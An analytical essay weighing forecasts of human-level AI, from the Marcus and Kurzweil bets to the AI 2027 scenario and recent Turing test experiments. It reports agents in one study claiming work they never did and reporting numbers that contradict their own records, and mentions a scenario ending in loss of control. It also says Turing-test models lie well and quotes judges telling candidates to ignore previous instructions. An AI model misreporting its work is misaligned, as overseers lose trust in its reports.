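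The two bets set very different standards. Marcus and Brundage described four of their ten tasks as ones to expect of ordinary adults, two as needing a human expert, and four as pushing the most proficient people to their limits, so eight successes require at least two from the hardest group. Kurzweil's definition of AGI requires only what an educated person can do, so AI could meet it by the end of 2027 and Marcus could still win. Forecasters saw the difference early. A January 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance that Marcus would win. Forecasters on the same site put the chance that AI would achieve more than two of the tasks on Marcus's 2022 list before 2030 at 96%.

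Marcus held his position in 2025. That February he wrote an article for Fortune under a headline saying that "pure scaling", meaning bigger networks with more data and computation, had failed to produce AGI. He also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of the year. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2 September 2026), he put the number solved so far at "approximately zero" and complained that machines still make things up.

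Marcus was more complimentary the next day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra kept compact notes on the state of each level and on what each control did, which ARC Prize called a symbolic world model. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed such explicit models of the world, and he called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". But he disputed the suggestion by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the system was AGI. He did not know how robust the ability was, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

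Marcus can fairly claim credit for saying that AI needed to represent the world explicitly. But OpenAI, which had bet heavily on large neural networks, produced that ability within the seven years he had thought might well be too short. OpenAI had not explained how the system worked, so outsiders could not tell how much of the advance came from scale rather than new methods of the kind he wanted. Marcus has shifted from arguing about what the systems lack to arguing about how dependable they are.

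Some of his 2022 assessment is out of date. He wrote then that neural networks were much worse at planning, reading and understanding language than at recognising objects, and that this had barely changed in about five years. AI systems now read long documents, write working software and solve open problems in mathematics, often with proofs that a computer can check. Their ability to write such proofs makes "approximately zero" look too harsh, although the bet demands twenty successes out of twenty on papers from different areas of mathematics, and no panel has yet ruled. Self-driving cars, his favourite example of trouble with rare events, now have a better safety record than human drivers where they operate.

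He has done better on short deadlines. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, an open letter from April 2024, he correctly bet against Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. By August 2026, Musk was predicting that AI would be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027.

Musk's record does not show that forecasts of AI generally run too fast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected too little, including AI experts, the public and, most of all, superforecasters, who have a proven record of predicting world events. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months typically took six to 18. The period is short, but the results suggest that scepticism is not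 necessarily the cautious choice.

Whether Marcus is right about 2029 now depends largely on what "reliably" means. A model that correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about a new novel has done something he doubted, but it may still invent a scene in one of the other five answers. Kurzweil's definition does not include an acceptable failure rate. Educated people also make mistakes, but usually kinds that their colleagues can anticipate.

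### Work that nobody can easily mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan start from a much higher opinion of the technology. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with answers that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of pass-or-fail results from program tests, but no such test exists for whether a research question was worth asking.

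Kapoor's team tested this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of an article by Nature Portfolio, describes the method. The researchers gave each paper's research question to an AI system built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The original authors then scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6.

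The system did the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a plausible literature review and caught some of its own fabrications. Its judgement was weaker. It settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and shrank its conclusions until they meant little. It also left much of its time and computing budget unused.

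Two other tests from October 2026 support the same conclusion. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026), nine leading AI agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, in fields from plasma physics to materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished directions from their own work and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

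These results have limits. Authors may prefer their own approach, and some experts told Nature that tighter controls on the system would fix some of its faults. Developers have also released stronger models since Opus 4.8, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests on newer ones. The agent also had six days to do work that probably took people much longer.

OpenAI's figures suggest faster progress in the middle ground. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, according to the company, its agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. But they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Code is comparatively easy to test, and the Owen and Bye experiment had a numerical target, so the difficulty of checking answers cannot be the whole explanation. The length and novelty of the tasks probably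 matter too, and if they do, the gap may narrow as agents learn to work for longer.

Kapoor and colleagues' account of the present holds up, though the line between the two kinds of task is blurred. Their longer-term claim that the gap is growing is unsettled, and their own repeated tests could refute it.

### Why one date is a poor question

Kapoor and colleagues also hold that people and organisations, more than machine ability, will set the pace at which AI changes society. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet, which transformed the world without behaving like a new species with plans of its own. The 2026 essay sorts opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. It criticises both those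 who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system becomes better than any chemist at designing drugs. Patients would not benefit that year, because clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. When patients benefit therefore depends on choices that nobody has made yet, as well as on the AI.

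A question such as "when will machines surpass humans?" combines several dates into one. Machines passed people at chess in the 1990s and may pass them at routine programming long before they can run a good research project. Most organisations reorganise their work around each ability only later, perhaps decades later. Someone who says "2029" could be right about programming, wrong about research and far too early about adoption in hospitals. Arguing about a single year hides the more important disagreement over which abilities come first and how fast people put them to use.

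Kurzweil's defenders have a good answer to part of this. His 2024 forecast is about what a machine can do, so slow adoption cannot make it false. A single date also makes sense when the definition and the judges are fixed, as in his bet with Kapor. Only the weakness on open-ended work threatens that version of the forecast, because educated people do such work every day.

People who expect rapid change argue that a sufficiently capable AI would remove the obstacles itself, for instance by designing faster trials and doing the paperwork. Nobody can test that until such a system exists. The argument does not help the 1999 version of Kurzweil's forecast, which had farms, factories and transport running almost without people by 2029. To meet that date, employers would have to replace most workers in those industries within about three years, using robots that mostly do not yet exist.

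## The case that human-level AI comes before 2029

Other critics of Kurzweil's date think it is too late. Four academics argued in February 2026 that machines already have general intelligence. A group of forecasters expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 and to improve quickly after that. Several heads of AI companies have also predicted human-level AI before 2029.

### The claim that AGI already exists

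In a comment that the journal Nature invited, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who work in computer science, linguistics and data science, had discussed the question for a year, according to Johnson, who covered the comment for the University of California. Their argument runs roughly like this:

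1. People have general intelligence. Some scholars deny that anyone has it, but the authors set that view aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.
2. General intelligence comes in degrees and varies from person to person, so a system can have it without matching every human ability.
3. A fair comparison judges machines as people judge one another, by what they can do, and does not favor human ways of doing it.
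4. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do well enough by that standard. Among other things, they can pass as human in conversation with people who don't know what they are talking to.
5. So, by reasonable standards, machines already have general intelligence.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that general intelligence comes in degrees. That requires choosing a cutoff, and Chen and colleagues chose a fairly low one, since an ordinary person meets it without being able to do most jobs. A model that writes good essays and solves hard equations but does badly at running a small office for a month could meet their cutoff and still fall short of Kurzweil's 2024 definition of AGI.

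Replies came within days. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, disputed some details of the argument and suggested that the answer to the title question might be yes in one sense and no in another. Rodriguez Louro, a linguist, and Rodger, a biologist, objected more broadly to such comparisons in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026). They argued that human intelligence is social and depends on bodies and groups, so a contest between an AI and one person leaves out most of it. That is a good reason to doubt that a machine has surpassed humanity, but a weaker objection to the claim that a machine can do what one educated person does at a desk.

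Critics have also objected to judging people and machines by behavior alone. They argue that the concept of intelligence comes from human beings, whose minds nobody fully understands, whereas engineers built language models and know that they trained them to predict text. They therefore consider the same answer weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. This objection is weakened by the fact that knowing how they trained a network mostly doesn't tell engineers how it works inside.

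Chen and colleagues criticize skeptics whose theories "retreat before each new success". That is a fair criticism of anyone who names a new missing ability each time machines acquire the last one, but it doesn't apply to Marcus, who listed his five tasks for 2029 seven years in advance.

Kurzweil is less bold than Chen and colleagues, since he did not expect the systems of 2026 to convince most people. The dispute over the Nature comment looks like level 3 on his 1990 scale, where people disagree about whether a machine has passed.

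### How AI could speed up its own improvement

The other argument for an early date concerns what happens once AI is good at AI research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents this argument through a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One co-author, Eli Lifland, ranks first on the RAND research institute's forecasting leaderboard.

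AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that trains its models to be especially good at AI research. In early 2026, the models write code that helps OpenBrain's methods improve 50% faster than they would without AI. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes as well as the best human engineers. Research speeds up only about fourfold, because coding is one part of the job and the copies have to wait for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips.

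Humans still choose most of the experiments at this stage. The next models learn to choose them too, and by September 2027 one of them is better at AI research than any person. Hundreds of thousands of copies, each thinking about fifty times as fast as a human, improve the company's methods at about fifty times the old pace. By the end of the year they have built a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms the best people at every mental task. In one of the scenario's two endings, the company slows down to regain control of its systems, and in the other it keeps racing and loses control.

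Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that most of the speed-up in researchers' work does not carry over into faster progress in the finished models. A model's ability depends on the computation used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company wants to double its overall pace while its supply of chips grows at the usual rate, the whole increase must come from better methods. If methods normally account for half of the growth, they have to improve three times as fast, and if they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast.

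Better methods in turn require both labor and computers to run experiments on. Cotra assumed that the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of labor. Allowing for some uncertainty, she supposed that methods would improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor. Keeping up that pace takes still more, because good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. She estimated roughly ten times the labor in total. She stressed that this would be more like giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside than like hiring ten times as many people, because large teams waste effort.

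Such a loop runs away only if the research labor supplied by better AI outpaces the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In the growth equation dW/dt = Wᵃ, this means that a is above 1. *AI 2027* assumed that the extra labor would outpace the difficulty for at least a year.

### How the scenario has fared

The introduction to *AI 2027* says that 2027 was the authors' most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

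Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had forecast. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions, such as AI assistants that could book a trip but that few people used, were on schedule.

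In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even that was too early because they expected growth in computing and hiring to slow, and they preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030.

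AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole scenario, was much further behind. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that it stood at only 17% of the predicted level by the authors' own estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo said this was mainly because they had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, before the scenario began.

Their dates moved later around the end of 2025 and then came forward again. The milestone they tracked most closely is the "automated coder". An AI reaches it when a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The medians for that point were:

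| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| around the end of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Some newspapers reported the first of these forecasts as a retreat, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says their stories contained substantial errors. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change of direction in April. New models could complete longer software tasks than the forecasters had expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the standard he thought an automated coder would have to meet.

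In their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) started from the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at twofold, assumed that the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, the date becomes the end of 2027. Kokotajlo combined this method with others to get November 2027. Lifland was far less certain, giving a 10% chance that the automated coder arrives by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after October 2070.

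The argument therefore depends heavily on the size of the current speed-up, and estimates of it differ enormously. An experiment by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in early 2026. METR thought this too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of about fourfold in April and about twelvefold by November, though staff probably overestimate. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculated that AI had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He based this on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, and he assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with the result.

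### The November 2026 forecasts

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, although it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The published measure is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many test scores. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

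Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

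An AI that excels only at AI research would not meet Kurzweil's definition of AGI, since it might be a poor accountant or history teacher, while one that could do all white-collar work would exceed it. Lifland and colleagues expect the first kind of AI to build the second quickly, so their case for AGI before 2029 depends on that feedback loop as well as on reaching the first kind.

Several methods gave 2027, but most of them start from Anthropic's recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 weakens considerably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He added in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, and that small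 changes in the rate of acceleration can shift such dates a great deal.

The evidence on research judgment is also mixed. In Owen and Bye's October test, AI agents did much worse than people at inventing a training method. But Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research is worth pursuing, on tasks with checkable answers. Both results can be true. AI may be speeding up Anthropic mainly by doing the engineering around people's ideas, and that speedup ends once the ideas are the slowest part.

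All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The authors want companies to pause. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research.

### What company leaders have forecast

When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, though their definitions differ and some of their dates are more possibilities than forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he described in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work on its own for days or weeks.

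| Who and when | Date forecast | What would exist | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, May 2022 | 2029 | AGI | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, October 2024 | as early as 2026, possibly much later | powerful AI | Too loose to fail |
| Elon Musk, by April 2024 | around the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any one human | Wrong |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | by January 2029, the end of the US presidential term | AGI | Not yet due |
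| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | 2028 to 2030 | AI with all human cognitive abilities | Not yet due |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | late 2026 or early 2027 | powerful AI | A few months left |
| Elon Musk, by early 2026 | 2026 | AGI | Under four weeks left, and no general agreement that it exists |
| Elon Musk, by August 2026 | end of 2027 | AI superhuman at all digital work | Not yet due |

Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave his date to Bloomberg, and Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave his to the newsletter Big Technology. Only Musk's forecast, for 2025, has clearly run out. Anthropic's will be the next serious test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but calls it unlikely to come true and says it would be better to have intermediate predictions that people could check sooner.

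All four men stand to gain if investors and recruits believe that human-level AI is close, which is a reason to discount their dates, but Todd's scoring of recent forecasts suggests discounting them only modestly. The amount should depend on the person, because a shared motive cannot explain why Hassabis allowed until 2030 while Musk kept choosing a date a year or two away.

Leaders also see unreleased models and internal research first, so they have better evidence than outsiders, though they have a stronger motive to exaggerate. The AI Futures Project gives a little weight to what company researchers expect. It reasons that if nobody inside the companies thought AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be good evidence that it won't, so the fact that some insiders do expect it is some evidence that it will.

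Some of the insiders' statements are awkward for their employers. *Pacing the Frontier*, which insiders signed, warned that capabilities might outrun people's ability to control them, a claim that makes poor advertising. According to Cotra, who now works at METR, Anthropic stated in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Such filings are meant to sell shares, but a company can be sued for misleading investors in them. Cotra interpreted the METR report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

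## Has a machine passed the Turing test that the forecast named?

No machine has passed the Turing test that Kapor and Kurzweil set out for their 2002 bet, and there is no public record that anyone has run it. By writing down how a machine could win, they avoided much of the disagreement about what would count as AGI, which is common among people who disagree about when it will arrive. Machines have passed easier Turing tests in controlled experiments since 2025. The conversations in those experiments lasted five minutes at first and now last half an hour or more.

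### The rules of the bet

Each man staked $10,000. *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) introduced the wager to readers of Wired magazine as one of the first in a scheme called Long Bets, which invests the stakes until a bet ends. The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit, administers the bet.

Under the rules, published as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), a three-person committee runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the foundation appoints someone with a "middle ground" position. The committee then picks three judges and three human participants, called foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation.

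One computer competes against the three foils. In each trial, the three judges each exchange text messages with every candidate for two hours, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. A session consists of at least three trials. All the candidates try to seem human, and any of them may invent a life story. The foils must be people without neural implants, genetic enhancement or help from machine intelligence. Taken literally, the ban on machine help might exclude anyone who regularly uses a chatbot, so the committee will probably have to treat it as a ban on using AI during the interviews.

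After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- at least two of the three judges label it human;
- its median rank, the middle one of its three ranks, equals or beats the median rank of at least two foils.

Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median |
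|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer ties with Foil 2 and beats Foil 3, so it meets the rank condition even though Foil 1 seemed more human. It passes if at least two judges also labeled it human.

A computer can fool two judges and still fail the ranking requirement. Suppose Judges A and B each mistake a different human foil for the computer and rank the computer just above that foil, while Judge C ranks the computer last. The computer's ranks are 2, 2 and 1, with a median of 2. The foils' medians can then be 2, 3 and 4, so that the computer matches only one of them.

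Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify how many trials in a session the computer has to pass, and that omission could decide the bet. Suppose the computer imitates people so well that the judges can only guess, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. Counting every possible set of rankings gives this computer a 56% chance of passing any one trial. Its chance of passing a session of three trials is 92% if it needs to pass only one, 59% if it needs two, and 18% if it needs all three. The committee can fill in such details, and it would be wise to do so before anyone knows the results.

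Kurzweil, another committee member or the foundation can call a test session at any time and choose the computer. Committee members who want a session before the final one in 2029 must raise the money for it, and the foundation can refuse to run more than two early sessions. Kurzweil wins only if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was the first machine to pass the Turing test, and Kurzweil began receiving congratulations on winning his bet. According to Business Insider India's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014), the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy who spoke English as a second language. After five-minute conversations, 33% of the 30 judges believed it was human.

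The organizers counted this as a pass because it exceeded 30%, a threshold that people often attribute to Turing. The figure is related to his prediction that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on a variant of the test, points out that this prediction is separate from the test itself. Turing based the test on a parlor game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and asked whether judges would go wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. Goostman therefore reached the milestone in Turing's forecast 14 years late.

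Kurzweil did not accept that the chatbot had passed. He argued that its character was "effectively a restriction" on the conversation, although the organizers had stressed that judges could ask about anything. A judge will forgive a child writing in a foreign language for gaps that would expose an adult. Kurzweil also thought a program could easily fool naive judges in five minutes. When he tried the chatbot himself, it lost track of the conversation and repeated itself word for word. It called him a confused cyborg when he asked if it remembered where he lived, which he had told it several times.

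*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) noted that Goostman had not taken the test that the bet requires, so Kurzweil had no claim to the money in any case. But by publicly rejecting the result, he committed himself to a standard, and he predicted more premature announcements. A fair way to judge later claims is to ask whether they overcome his objections to this one.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

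In March 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released much stronger evidence in a preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. The journal PNAS published an extended version in May 2026.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person being judged. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A judge who guessed would be right half the time. The median round had eight messages.

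The researchers gave some of the AI systems minimal instructions, telling them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, along with some background on the game and recent news. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

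| System | Instructions | Games in which the judge picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | minimal | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | minimal | 36% |
| ELIZA | fixed rules | 23% |
| GPT-4o | minimal | 21% |

The judges usually recognized that ELIZA was a machine, so they were not guessing blindly. Yet they picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human well over half the time, so they found it more convincing than the real people it competed against. Jones and Bergen attribute this to judges comparing each candidate with their own idea of how people behave, which a machine can fit better than an actual person who types dull or odd replies. They add that the humans might have done as well if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

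The persona resembles Goostman's, since a shy young person can also get away with short, vague answers. But GPT-4.5 did not pose as a child or as someone struggling with English, and its judges could compare it directly with a real person. Jones and Bergen also argue that every machine needs some instructions, and that without any, a language model would admit to being an AI. The gap between 36% and 73% still shows how much the researchers contributed, since they chose the best of five prompts and seven models in an earlier trial. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear human-like but might be less able to work out how to do so.

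Kurzweil's other objections to Goostman, the five-minute limit and the naive judges, apply fully to GPT-4.5's test. The judges were students earning course credit and online workers, and nobody selected them for skill or offered them a prize for being right. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. GPT-4.5 passed the standard form of the test, but the bet gives each judge at least 24 times as long with each candidate, and a committee that includes Kapor or his representative will choose the judges.

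### Longer conversations and better judges

Jones and Bergen ran the experiment again with 15-minute games that judges could not end early. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Over 396 games with 205 people from Prolific, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time did not help the judges. GPT-5's lead over the humans was marginally significant, so the result is best described as a tie or a slight win for GPT-5.

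The longest test of 2026 had no time limit, and its games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran it in Finnish because the language is less well represented in models' training text and its everyday form differs greatly from the written one. Before collecting the data, they publicly recorded their prediction that judges would spot the machine.

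Each of the 36 judges sent every question to two anonymous respondents, a person and ChatGPT 5.2, and saw both answers together. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The machine passed, though the researchers had predicted it would fail. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and let it write its own instructions rather than writing a persona for it. This weakens the objection that a machine passes only when people tell it how.

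The judges went wrong mainly by trusting style. They relied on slang, grammar or typing errors in about a third of their assessments, and were wrong more often than right when they did. One judge chose an answer because it lacked a comma and used a colloquial word form. Judges did better when they probed for known weaknesses of language models or asked about the respondent's memories and tastes.

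The test was easier for the model than its long duration suggests. Judges asked about five questions each on average, partly because every judge was also playing the human respondent for someone else. The software gave the model the rough length of the human's answer to match, which removed a clue that judges in the bet would have. The sample was also small. Even if judges could pick out the human 60% of the time, about one in five experiments of this size would produce a result at least this bad for them.

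A judge with two uninterrupted hours could try things that nobody attempts in a five-question exchange, such as inventing a card game, teaching it to the candidate and checking an hour later whether they play it well. She could also return to a story about a brother's wedding and ask who gave the speech. Current models keep much better track of a conversation than Goostman did, so these tests may not expose them. Attacking the persona directly would probably work better. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or told the candidate to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges thought to do this, but anyone who prepared for the bet would.

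It is less clear how much expertise helps. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper about AI copies of particular people, reviewed earlier experiments and noted that judges who knew language models or had more practice were better at detecting them. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for people who knew more about AI or used chatbots often. But questionnaire answers are a weak guide to how well a specialist would do after weeks of learning to catch machines, and no such specialist took part in these experiments. Jones and Bergen suggested recruiting experts and testing whether practice with feedback improves people's accuracy.

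Some evidence supports Kapor, who expected machines to fail when judges asked about bodily experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers, in which the judges knew climbing firsthand. A language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In Jones and Bergen's games, however, asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies, perhaps because models are trained on so many accounts of experiences such as falling in love. Three judges with firsthand experience of the same activity, such as climbing or nursing, might therefore be more likely to expose the machine than three professors.

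Kapor and Kurzweil chose to run their bet's test in text, which also made it easier for a machine than a spoken test would have been. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best English-speaking voice system for a person 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers. Those voice systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

### The odds, and the missing session

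The most recent odds available for the bet are about a year old. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked about this exact test, and by 30 October 2025 the forecast from 525 people stood at 85%. The odds were much lower on Manifold, where people bet with play money. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025, and on 24 November 2025 another Manifold page, *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, listed two similar questions at 52% and 55%.

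The forecast on a related Metaculus question is closer to the lower figures. In October 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was 10 May 2029, which implies only a little better than an even chance by the end of 2029. That question covers any sufficiently hard test, possibly one stricter than the bet's, so the two Metaculus forecasts do not contradict each other, but 85% still looks high.

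All these figures predate the Finnish test and the publication of the 15-minute one, and forecasters today would probably rate the machines more highly. But the bet also depends on someone holding a session and entering a computer, which then has to pass as many trials as the committee requires. In a copy of Manifold's *AGI When?* saved in May 2026, one trader doubted that anyone had planned an official test. Another expected the foundation to hold one in 2029, as the rules provide.

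The same trader thought Kurzweil should lose on a technicality, because no company would train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. Experiments so far suggest otherwise. Jones told UC San Diego that "the Turing test is a game about lying for the models", and that they seemed very good at it. His team needed only a written prompt, and one of its successful models, LLaMa, is free for anyone to download and modify. A company might still refuse to enter its best system in a public contest of deception, but a rival or an enthusiast could enter a weaker one.

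The bet could also end without a test. Under the original Long Bets rules, the organizers accept the result if both bettors agree on it when the period ends, and otherwise decide it themselves. Kapor could therefore concede if he became convinced that a machine would pass, and Kurzweil could concede if no computer had passed. Neither appears to have conceded.

### Intelligence or imitation

Turing proposed the test because he thought that judges who cannot tell a person from a machine have no grounds for calling only one of them intelligent. An old objection is that people are poor judges, since they readily see a mind behind simple behavior. The experiments give this objection some support. Judges picked ELIZA as the human about as often as they picked GPT-4o with minimal instructions, sometimes because ELIZA was rude or sarcastic and they did not expect that from an AI.

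Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, which overlaps with intelligence but is not the same. In 1950 a machine that could discuss poetry and do arithmetic would have stood out from other machines, but today knowing too much makes a candidate seem less human. One of the reasons that most often led judges to the right answer was that a candidate seemed human because it did not know something an AI would know.

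They are too generous in still denying that a machine can pass on "cheap tricks" alone, on the grounds that it has to seem more human than half of the people it competes with. If judges choose by slang and missing commas, a machine that uses slang and leaves out commas can beat a real person, and the Finnish judges made that mistake repeatedly. Passing a five-minute test is good evidence that a machine can hold a fluent, socially skilled conversation, but weak evidence of anything else.

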